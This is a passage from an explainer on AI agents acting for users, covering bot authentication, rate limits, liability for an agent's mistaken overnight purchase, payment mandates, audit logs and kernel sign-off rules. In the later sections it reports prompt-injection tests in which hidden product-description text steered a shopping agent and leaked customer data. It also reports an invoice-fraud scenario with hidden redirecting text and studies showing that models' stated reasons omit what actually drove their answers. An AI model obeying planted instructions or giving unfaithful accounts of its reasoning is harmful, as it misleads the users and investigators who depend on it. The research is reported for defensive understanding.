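An impostor can copy the name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Someone who intercepts a signed request could reuse its signature until it expires, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

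The signature proves only that a holder of the key sent the request. It doesn't establish that the agent is harmless, and tracing the agent to its owner takes further evidence. An operator whose agent gets blocked can also start again under another web address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Since an identified bot can still misbehave, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces continuing checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down after a 429 error.

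Adoption is partial. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, describes its implementation as experimental, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses. The IETF's working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, after the protocol had been in production use for more than a year. Most web requests still carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that sites cannot tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person.

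Signed requests let a site give each signer its own bucket, but a signer is often a company with many users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that intermediaries hide the user from servers. If every customer of an agent company shares one bucket, the shop owner's agent may get a 429 error because other customers' agents have used up the tokens. If each customer has a separate signing address, one customer could create a hundred. A key tied to a named person would prevent that, but the draft advises against such keys because sites could use them to track people.

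### Counting owners or charging for use

Companies that sell access to software have long had customers who hold many keys. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes token buckets that apply to a whole organisation. A customer can divide its allowance among teams, but the organisation's limit applies even if the teams' limits add up to more. If the supplier also applied its limit to the whole organisation, the hundred agents would share 86,460 requests a day instead of getting 86,460 each.

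An owner could still register a hundred organisations. Anthropic makes this less rewarding by starting new customers below its standard limits and raising those limits as an account builds up a history. It also caps spending at $500 a month on the lowest standard tier, so an agent left running can't keep spending indefinitely. These controls don't depend on customers working at human speed. The same tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to one of Anthropic's main models, a rate that only software could use.

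A supplier that charges for each request doesn't need to count identities. Suppose it charged a tenth of a cent per request. The owner's browsing would cost her 18 cents a day, one agent at the limit would cost about $86, and a hundred agents $8,646. Splitting the work among more keys wouldn't reduce the bill. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wants to charge agents "fractions of a penny for every request", The Stack reports. In July 2025 the company opened a private trial of paid crawling, in which a site can answer a crawler with error code 402, "Payment Required".

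Publishers have another reason to charge AI crawlers, which send back few visitors for the pages they fetch. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent back, OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000, according to Cloudflare data in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

Charging per request deters only people who value the access at less than the price. A ticket tout would still pay a tenth of a cent per request. If the supplier charges only agents, it has to recognise them, and agents then have a reason to pose as people. Charging everyone above a free allowance would spare ordinary customers, but someone with a hundred accounts would get a hundred free allowances.

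Sites can also slow agents down. Cloudflare plans to offer a queue that lets legitimate agents, such as shopping assistants, through at a pace the site can handle. A delay of a few minutes makes very little difference to an unattended agent that has all night to work.

### Proving that there is a person

A site that sets a limit per person has to know whether two accounts belong to different people. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing their name. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so sites can't combine their records about the holder.

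A credential doesn't prove that its holder is at the keyboard, since the shop owner could let her agent use hers overnight. That is acceptable for a rate limit, because all her agents would share the same limit. But the credential doesn't help a dating site that wants to be sure its members write their own messages. People might also rent out their credentials, though finding a hundred people willing to do that is harder than getting a hundred email addresses.

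People give up privacy mainly when they enrol. To stop anyone from enrolling twice, the issuer needs evidence that is hard to duplicate, such as a passport or an iris scan, and it has to keep something to compare new applicants with. If iris data leaks, people can't change their irises as they would a password. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, uses iris scans and had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025, by its own count. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there.

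Sites might also require credentials for ordinary reading. People without documents would then lose access, and everyone else's anonymity would depend on the issuer and the cryptography. That seems hard to justify just to protect a server from heavy traffic, when prices or limits per account might be enough. The case for credentials is stronger for online petitions and polls, which are meant to count people.

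### When effort was the limit

Some institutions never needed a rate limit because preparing a submission took so much work. That work is one of Surden's latent constraints, and AI can remove it even when a person still submits the result.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission, made all submissions public and required a video for each paper. STOC's public list still showed 1,665 papers in early November 2026, roughly double the usual number.

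The cap of five has the same weakness as a bucket per key, because it limits each author but not the number of authors. Five is also probably more than most of them would have submitted anyway. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules. Submissions to two related conferences earlier in the year, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, so STOC's rules don't seem to have reduced submissions much. But STOC's deadline came later, when AI models were better. The growth also doesn't show that the extra papers are bad, since AI now helps people solve problems they couldn't solve before.

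The video is a more direct replacement for the lost effort. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video in which a listed author is visible and gives the talk in person. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The videos weren't due until 16 November, so the figure of 1,665 doesn't show how many papers this rule removed. An author who understands the work can record a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't would have to learn the material or read out a script. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

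At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch them, which saves time but makes it easier for a weak talk to go unnoticed.

Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. ICLR has a policy it calls a rate limit, which allows 20 papers per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. Adding an unknown name to get around the cap therefore gains one extra paper instead of 20. The rule also stops a newcomer with two good papers from submitting both.

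Software projects that pay for reports of security flaws have the same problem. The free data-transfer program curl started a bug bounty in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says over 15% of reports used to be genuine. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in plausible reports written by chatbots, which volunteers had to check.

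AI can also find real flaws in curl. In autumn 2025 the project merged about 50 fixes based on a list that one researcher had produced with AI tools. But worthless reports now took almost no effort to write, and experts still had to spend time dismissing them. Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. That removed the main reason to send careless reports, but it also means researchers who find real flaws no longer get paid.

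## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment nobody wanted?

After the overnight agent passed the supplier's bot checks and accepted its terms, it paid £2,000 for 400 units. The owner may have a binding contract with the supplier, but she can still ask her bank for the money back. Her chances depend mainly on whether payment law treats the payment as authorised. The bank would normally refund all or nearly all of the loss if a thief had used her card, but she normally bears the loss if she authorised the payment, even if she regrets the purchase. An agent that buys ten times too much with a card its owner gave it doesn't closely resemble either case.

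### A "person other than the consumer"

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which still applies, a transfer is unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it without "actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50 to unauthorised transfers, and one who takes longer usually loses at most $500.

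A "person" here is a human being or an organisation, so the agent can't have initiated the transfer. A bank would probably argue that the owner initiated it, using the agent as a tool, much as the appeals judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity viewed the shopping assistant. If that argument is right, the transfer wasn't unauthorised.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. A company counts as a person, so the exclusion could apply to the company running the agent, even if the owner argues that the company initiated the payment because its servers chose the supplier and submitted her card details. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lists debit cards, PINs and "other means" of starting a transfer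 as access devices. Under the same guidance, a consumer who lends her card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person spends more than she allowed.

She might argue that nobody initiated the payment, because no person chose it. That wouldn't help, since the definition requires a person to have initiated it. Regulation E fits the overnight order poorly, but the outcome is fairly predictable because the owner bears the loss on every reading.

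Having received the goods also makes it harder for the shop owner to recover her loss. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with its user's debit card, and points out that the user would have to show she received no benefit. The shop owner needed 40 of her 400 units and could probably sell some of the rest. The paper also notes that banks can be liable for "incorrect" transfers. That category seems a poor fit here, because the mistake was in the order and the bank sent exactly the sum the supplier charged.

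As with contracts, theft is the easy case, because the owner never gave the attackers the card details or permission to use them. Planted instructions are again harder, because the agent makes the payment and the attackers never hold the card.

Regulation E also covers only accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes (CFPB, 2016). If the agent paid from the shop's business account, the owner's rights come mostly from her agreement with the bank and from commercial law.

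### What a British payer has consented to

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but she can consent in advance and doesn't have to approve each payment. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, gives the hypothetical example of a very small firm whose agent settles invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the firm authorised this payment by letting the agent settle invoices. The firm can reply that it only gave the agent permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details, not anyone the agent selects. The regulations don't make clear which of these permissions a customer gives when she sets up an agent.

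Since October 2024, Britain has also required payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The scheme covers very small businesses as well as consumers. But its definition refers to a fraudster manipulating or deceiving "a consumer", and RUSI finds no clear answer on whether the scheme applies when a fraudster deceives only the AI agent.

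The overnight order is simpler, and worse for the owner. Nobody deceived anyone, so the fraud scheme doesn't apply, and her instruction to keep the shop stocked was probably broad enough to count as consent to buying stock.

### Approving an amount and a payee

European law also requires a check before the money moves. Under strong customer authentication, a payer must identify herself with at least two of the following: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The EU introduced this in its second Payment Services Directive, and Britain kept a similar rule after leaving. For online payments, the approval must also belong to one specific transaction, which is called dynamic linking:

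1. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee.
2. She approves, and her authentication generates a code tied to both.
3. The bank checks that the payment it is about to make has the same amount and payee.
4. If either has changed, the code is invalid and she has to approve again.

The owner can't give this approval at six in the evening, because the agent hasn't chosen a supplier or a quantity yet. When it chooses them at 2 a.m., the bank would normally send a request to her phone, and the payment would wait or fail. In the morning she would see £2,000 next to the name of a supplier she didn't recognise. She wouldn't necessarily see the quantity, 400, because the rule covers the amount and the payee but not the contents of the basket.

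Banks may skip strong authentication for online payments up to €30, within a cumulative limit, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. They may also skip it for payees on a list the customer has approved, and for low-risk payments of up to €500 if the payment firm's fraud rates are low enough. None of these exemptions fits a £2,000 payment to a new supplier. Another exemption covers dedicated corporate payment systems, but a small shop paying by ordinary card wouldn't normally have such a system. Merchants can also collect later payments under an authority the customer has already approved, as with a subscription, but she has to know who the merchant is when she approves it.

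Strong authentication therefore still works when an agent shops unattended, but it stops the agent until the owner approves the payment. An agent that reorders from one approved supplier can often pay overnight, while one that is free to choose its supplier usually has to wait. The control fails if the agent can give the approval itself. For example, an agent that has the owner's password and can read her text messages may be able to enter a one-time code that the bank meant for her.

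Payment Expert (2026) describes the consent requirement as designed for people making deliberate decisions, and says existing rules on standing payment authorities only partly fit agents. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the British Treasury's February 2026 payments plan lists strong authentication and agent payments as areas of active work.

### Disputing a card payment

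Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own dispute procedure, the chargeback. The cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which usually recovers it from the merchant. The cardholder needs a recognised reason, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, or a wrong amount. If a supplier delivers all 400 units at the agreed price, the owner has none of these reasons. She might do better to ask the supplier to take 360 units back.

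American consumers have somewhat different rights with credit and debit cards. Credit card law lets them dispute a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, while Regulation E, which covers debit cards, mainly concerns the transfer itself. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the same difference applies to agents' purchases. It also points out that banks may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

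### Signing the instruction as well as the payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to give banks and merchants that missing record. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, backed its launch in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The original version used three signed records, called mandates, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment.

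The current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which covers one finished order. The shop's overnight purchase would run as follows:

1. Before the owner leaves, the agent drafts open mandates. They might allow one order for a certain product, costing at most £250, before 6 a.m.
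2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and not by an AI model, shows her these limits. She approves them, and the system signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. She goes home. The agent finds a supplier and fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of the products and price.
4. The agent creates closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key.
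5. The credential provider, which holds her payment details, checks the payment mandates against her limits. If the payment is within them, it issues a credential for this purchase only.
6. The supplier checks the checkout mandates in the same way. Its payment processor then checks the credential and takes the money, and the parties issue signed receipts.

A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, links the records. In practice, nobody can find a different file with the same hash. If *C* is the supplier's signed basket, both closed mandates contain the hash *H(C)*. If someone later changes 40 units to 400, the result is a different basket, *C′*, and the check fails because *H(C′)* doesn't match *H(C)*.

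The hash prevents changes after the agent signs. But if the agent puts 400 units in the basket before signing, the signatures and hashes are all correct. As with delegated access tokens, only the £250 limit stops that order. If the owner had signed a limit of £2,500, the order would have gone through, with good evidence that she allowed it.

AP2 doesn't determine who bears a loss, and it leaves dispute resolution to others. Its mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, though, which should make some disputes easier to resolve. The owner would have a strong argument that the credential provider should pay if it accepted a payment above the limit she signed, but a weak one if the order was within her limits.

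The mandates also don't remove the European difficulty. The owner signs the open mandates before anyone knows the payee and the exact amount, and the agent signs once those are known. Unless an exemption applies, her bank would still need her approval.

### Card tokens that belong to an agent

Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both give the agent a token to use instead of the card number. The customer can limit what the agent spends, and the card network and the issuing bank can recognise the agent's payments. If something goes wrong, the bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card.

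These schemes can work alongside AP2, since a credential provider could release a network token after checking the mandates. AP2 works with many payment methods and ties the payment to a signed basket, but it has no dispute process of its own. The networks' schemes cover their own cards and have chargeback rules that already bind the banks on both sides. A network could therefore, without waiting for legislation, add a chargeback reason for agents that exceed a signed limit.

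When a customer gives an agent an ordinary card number, the bank receives neither a mandate nor a token. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (November 2026) reported that JPMorgan was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether AP2's signatures protect a shopper whose agent reads misleading material. They built a shopping agent on the original version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When a merchant's product description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the result clearly contradicted what the shopper wanted. The signatures remained valid. In ten further trials,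 a malicious user twice got the agent to reveal another customer's data.

The experiment was small and used one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with made-up data. It also used the version of AP2 in which the shopper approves the basket before paying, so the shopper could still reject a bad recommendation. When an agent acts unattended, nobody approves the basket before payment.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined the current version, including unattended purchases. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five system setups. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with countermeasures. As in the earlier test, an attacker could succeed by influencing what the agent read before it signed, without forging a signature.

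These results support keeping mandates but setting tight limits on them. AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code at the supplier and the credential provider checks the limits again. A deceived agent could still buy the wrong shoes, but only within those limits.

### Who pays for the 400 units

Suppose that the supplier is honest and delivers everything. The result then depends on where the owner lives and how the agent paid:

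| How the agent paid | Likely result |
|---|---|
| US business account | Regulation E doesn't apply, so the owner pays unless her bank agreement or commercial law helps her |
| Owner's personal debit card in the US | The owner pays, because she gave the agent the card |
| UK or EU account, with strong authentication | The payment waits for her approval or fails |
| UK or EU account, with a code the agent entered itself | The owner probably pays, because she let the agent buy stock |
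| AP2 with a £250 limit | The credential provider refuses, and nobody loses anything |
| AP2 with a £2,500 limit | The payment succeeds, and her signed limit is evidence against her |

The owner bears the loss unless the payment is stopped before it goes out, because none of these routes reliably gets her a refund for an honest mistake by her own agent. A limit that applies before payment is therefore more useful to her than a right to complain afterwards.

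### What regulators have left to contract

By early December 2026, neither American nor British regulators had settled who bears the loss from an agent's mistaken payment, but several American banks had addressed it in their customer terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Citi, PNC and Citizens had joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in holding customers responsible for what third-party agents do with their accounts. Citi's terms hold the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, in effect since 24 November, warns that the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you".

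For honest mistakes, these terms mostly confirm what Regulation E already implies. Citi's clause on hacking goes further and may be unenforceable. The statute behind Regulation E doesn't let consumers waive its protections, so if a thief's transfer meets the definition of unauthorised, the bank's terms can't make the customer pay for it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

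Citi doesn't impose the added liability on customers who use its own agents. The bank has a fair reason to treat its own agents differently, because it can test and monitor them. But the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's agent makes fewer mistakes.

So far, officials have mostly stated aims. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Kaitlin Asrow, the state's acting financial superintendent, wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads. Regulators are also reportedly examining how banks assign liability for agents, according to *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

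In October, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Its November guidance keeps regulated firms responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from others (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). When a customer's own agent orders a payment, firms should establish what the customer has allowed it to do. The FCA leaves firms to consider whether to accept such payments at all, and what liabilities would follow.

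A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered proposed that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The advantage is that the companies best able to reduce such errors would pay for them. But someone would have to establish what the instructions were, and an instruction like "keep the shop stocked" sets no spending limit. A signed limit of £250 would make the proposal much easier to apply.

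Freshfields suggests that payment firms could meanwhile share the risk with agent developers by contract. A large bank can negotiate such an agreement, but a shop owner usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

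## What can an audit log or a signature prove about who acted?

If the shop owner disputes the order for 400 units, the first evidence anyone consults will probably be the supplier's audit log, the system's record of what its accounts do. A typical entry gives the account, the time, the operation, the object it affected and the result. The server checked only that the request carried valid credentials. People who read such entries usually conclude that the account's owner acted, which assumes that the owner shares the password with no one and operates the account personally.

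The assumption that an account's owner took the actions logged under it could fail badly long before AI agents existed. Between 1999 and 2015, British prosecutors prosecuted more than 900 sub-postmasters, in many cases based on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which ran it, could insert transactions that looked like the sub-postmaster's own. An agent that uses its owner's credentials creates the same mismatch between the recorded actor and the real one every time it runs, even when everything works as designed.

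### Two records of the same order

Suppose the supplier's server accepted the order at 2:14 a.m. If the agent was impersonating the owner, the log entry might read:

```
time       02:14:07
account    owner@shop.example
operation  orders.create
object     order 7731, 400 units, £2,000
result     accepted
```

South calls entries like this one "a black hole for accountability and forensics", because the owner would have left exactly the same record by placing the order herself. Under delegation, the access token names the agent as well as the user, and the server can log both:

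```
time       02:14:07
account    owner@shop.example
actor      stock-agent.example
grant      G-118, approved 17:52, orders.write
operation  orders.create
object     order 7731, 400 units, £2,000
result     accepted
```

The `grant` line refers to the owner's approval on the consent screen. A token may not carry this reference, so someone has to design the system to record it.

| Question | Impersonation entry | Delegation entry |
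|---|---|---|
| Whose account was it? | The owner's | The owner's |
| Did a person or software place the order? | Unknown | Software with the stock agent's token |
| Did the request have permission? | The credentials were valid | The token was valid, and the grant covered orders |
| What had the owner asked for? | Unknown | Access to ordering, but the task and quantity are unknown |
| Why 400 units? | Unknown | Unknown |

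The second entry would help the owner if thieves had used her password, because their order would have no `actor` line. It wouldn't help her show that an attacker had planted instructions on a web page, since a hijacked agent leaves the same entry as one that made a mistake. Neither entry shows whether she authorised the purchase in the legal sense, which depends on her instruction and her agreements with the bank and the supplier.

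An agent's name is also only as reliable as the process that issued it. South warns about services that let any program register itself and receive an identifier with no link to a real developer or organisation. A log containing such an identifier would name an agent that nobody can trace.

Inside companies, the account recorded in a log may not belong to the person who acted. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, report that agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. One of their interviewees, an AI governance professional in healthcare, described how a colleague without clearance for patient records could reach those records through an agent built by someone with clearance. A log that recorded only the account would show the colleague's request as the creator's.

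### Why a complete log may not explain the order

Elsayed and Jones, who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, interviewed ten practitioners at companies that were expanding their use of agents. The practitioners often valued decision traces above ordinary logs. A log records the agent's inputs and outputs, while a decision trace also includes the tools the agent used and the reasoning it wrote down. Elsayed and Jones call these traces a "gold-mine" for debugging.

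The record of tool use fits that description better than the written reasoning does. Suppose the trace contains the supplier's catalogue page, which lists the product in packs of ten, and the agent's request for 40 packs. The agent probably ordered 400 units because it mistook packs for single units, though it might instead have noticed the pack size and bought extra for a discount.

To find out, the investigator could run the agent again with the same instruction, sales figures and catalogue page. One run wouldn't be enough, because an AI model can respond differently to the same input. But if the agent ordered too much in 15 of 20 runs, and in none of another 20 with the page changed to show single units, the pack size would almost certainly be part of the cause. This test requires copies of everything the agent read and the exact model version. An ordinary audit log keeps neither, and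 the developer may have retired that model version by then.

The agent's own explanation of why it ordered 400 units is weak evidence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers hid hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that the stated reason is the real one.

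People also invent reasons for their actions, but an employee remembers something of the night in question, and a court can cross-examine her and punish her for lying. An agent questioned the next morning often has only the records the investigator has, so its answer is an interpretation of those records rather than new evidence. Reasoning that the agent wrote before placing the order is more useful. A note that 400 was ten times the usual quantity would show that the information was available to the agent, though the absence of such a note would prove very little.

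### A signature from someone who can answer for the work

Some controls avoid this problem by requiring a person to take responsibility at the start. Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch (proposed change). By adding it, they certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The line is plain text containing a name and an email address, so any program could type it.

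Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line because "only humans can legally certify" the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. These requirements followed a 2025 meeting at which kernel maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The patch that introduced them, Levin's *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, also added a notice to the kernel's documentation telling AI assistants to read the rules before contributing, which works only if they follow it. The maintainers later added a procedure for fixing bugs, under which an assistant must leave the report to a person and "never send anything itself".

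A genuine sign-off restores several human functions, because a person has agreed to a legal statement, can be found by others, and has a reputation to lose. It doesn't show that the signer read the code. Maintainers can partly test for that by asking questions about the patch, since a contributor who can't explain it probably didn't review it properly. If an agent types the sign-off line in its user's name without asking, the line serves none of these functions.

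### The label that most contributors left out

The kernel's rules originally also required an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model, but few patches had one. One participant in the kernel developers' discussion of the rule counted 706 labelled changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and wrote that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful". In July 2026, Corbet passed on a proposal to shorten the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" so that it no longer advertised particular products (*coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, 2026). He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before applying patches.

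The shorter label didn't solve the problem. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 had the label by its seventh test version, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whichever tools they used. In October, Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement. The rules no longer mention it.

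Jeff Layton, one of the developers who wanted to remove the label, had complained that nobody knew what the information was for. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, replied that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of such tools. A reliable label would be useful if one model turned out to make the same security mistake repeatedly, because maintainers could search for everything it had helped to write. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that without the label nobody can readily tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. It also quotes a report that maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the cover letter that introduces it rather than in the permanent record of changes.

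The sign-off rule has lasted longer partly because maintainers can act on what it requires. The person who signed is responsible whether or not the contributor used AI, so maintainers don't need to detect its use. When 10% of changes carry a label, maintainers can't infer much about the other 90%.

### When two roles need two people

Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. In many companies, the employee who enters a new supplier's bank details is not allowed to approve payments to that supplier. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch mistakes.

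Software teams use a similar rule for code. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, a team can require that someone other than the author approve each pull request before it becomes part of the project. A developer could otherwise get around this rule by telling GitHub's agent, Copilot, to write a change and then approving it, since Copilot is the formal author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it.

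This rule restores the function as long as the other reviewer is a person, because that person had no part in giving the instruction and may notice that it was a bad idea. The reviewer could still approve without looking, but that was just as true when people wrote all the code.

Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval of a pull request count towards the review requirement, so the second reviewer need not be a person (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, such as documentation. If someone changes the code afterwards, Copilot's approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. A few days before this change, GitHub's August 2026 update had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

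An AI reviewer can be good at catching errors and may well find bugs that a tired colleague would miss, but how much it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its changes badly wrong and a reviewer misses 20% of those. Out of every 1,000 changes, four bad ones then get through. If the reviewer is built on the same model as the agent and misses 80% of that model's mistakes, 16 get through, but the log would show an author and an approver in both cases.

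A bookkeeper who controls both the agent that adds suppliers and the agent that approves payments can commit fraud without an accomplice by paying a fake supplier, even though the records show two accounts. Companies could prevent this by requiring that different people control the two agents, but they would need to know who controls each one. A fixed check outside the bookkeeper's control, such as a bank comparing account names with account numbers, would also help and doesn't require a second person.

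### Giving each agent an identity and an owner

South describes four ways to identify agents, which can be combined:

- An enhanced service account treats the agent like any other company software but adds details such as its model, provider and version. South expects this to be the most common approach in companies in the near term.
- A delegated sub-identity derives from the user's own session, so the agent has a separate name but can't act without the user's authority.
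- Federated identity lets organisations verify each other's agents without sharing a central identity provider.
- A portable identity belongs to one running copy of an agent, which proves who it is with its own cryptographic keys.

A delegated sub-identity that the supplier can verify would be most useful for the overnight order. A model name alone wouldn't help the supplier much, because thousands of customers may use the same model.

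Older systems often can't handle these identities. South suggests a gateway that checks the agent's token and exchanges it for the simple key the old system expects. The old system's log would show only that key, so investigators would need the gateway's log to see which agent had acted and for whom. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees also want a record of the permissions active when an agent acted, so they can tell whether it had more access than its task required.

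Even with good identifiers, the evidence about one order is spread across several companies. The supplier has the order, the authorization server has the grant, and the agent's developer probably has the instruction and the trace. A shared reference number, passed along with each request, would let an investigator match these records, but each company would still have to keep its records and agree to hand them over.

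A registry links an agent's identifier to a responsible person. Many companies already use a standard called SCIM to create accounts when employees join and remove them when they leave. South describes a draft extension that would do the same for agents and list each agent's owners and groups. Deleting an agent's entry should remove its access from every connected system. But a registry covers only the agents and credentials registered in it. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would still have worked even if the company had kept a perfect list of its agents.

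### Logs that reveal later changes

A log is poor evidence if the company that keeps it can rewrite it. The supplier could change 40 units to 400 after the owner complains, or an agent with administrator access could delete the record of its own mistake. In a tamper-evident log, anyone with the right information can detect such changes. The simplest version links each entry to the previous one with a hash, the kind of short fingerprint that Google's payment protocol also uses. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, the log computes

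*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

so each hash depends on every entry up to that point. Changing entry 7 changes *h*₇ and all the hashes after it.

The supplier could still alter entry 7 and recalculate the rest. To rule this out, it has to give a recent hash to someone it doesn't control, such as by sending one to each customer every hour. An altered log would no longer match the hashes the customers hold. Checking the whole chain is slow, so larger systems arrange the hashes in a tree. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that one entry is included. Public logs of website security certificates have worked this way for years.

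These techniques don't need a person at any step, and they work equally well for people and agents. But they protect only what the system wrote down. If the software logs the agent's action under the owner's name, the hashes will preserve that error. They also can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

### How many organisations can trace their agents?

Companies want to trace what agents do. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 76.1% rated audit trails of agents' logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave that rating to safeguards that automatically block agents from breaking company policy. Almost all of their interviewees considered an inventory of agents the necessary first step, and some companies had created thousands of agents without comparable controls. Credo AI sells governance software, so it has a commercial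 interest in these concerns.

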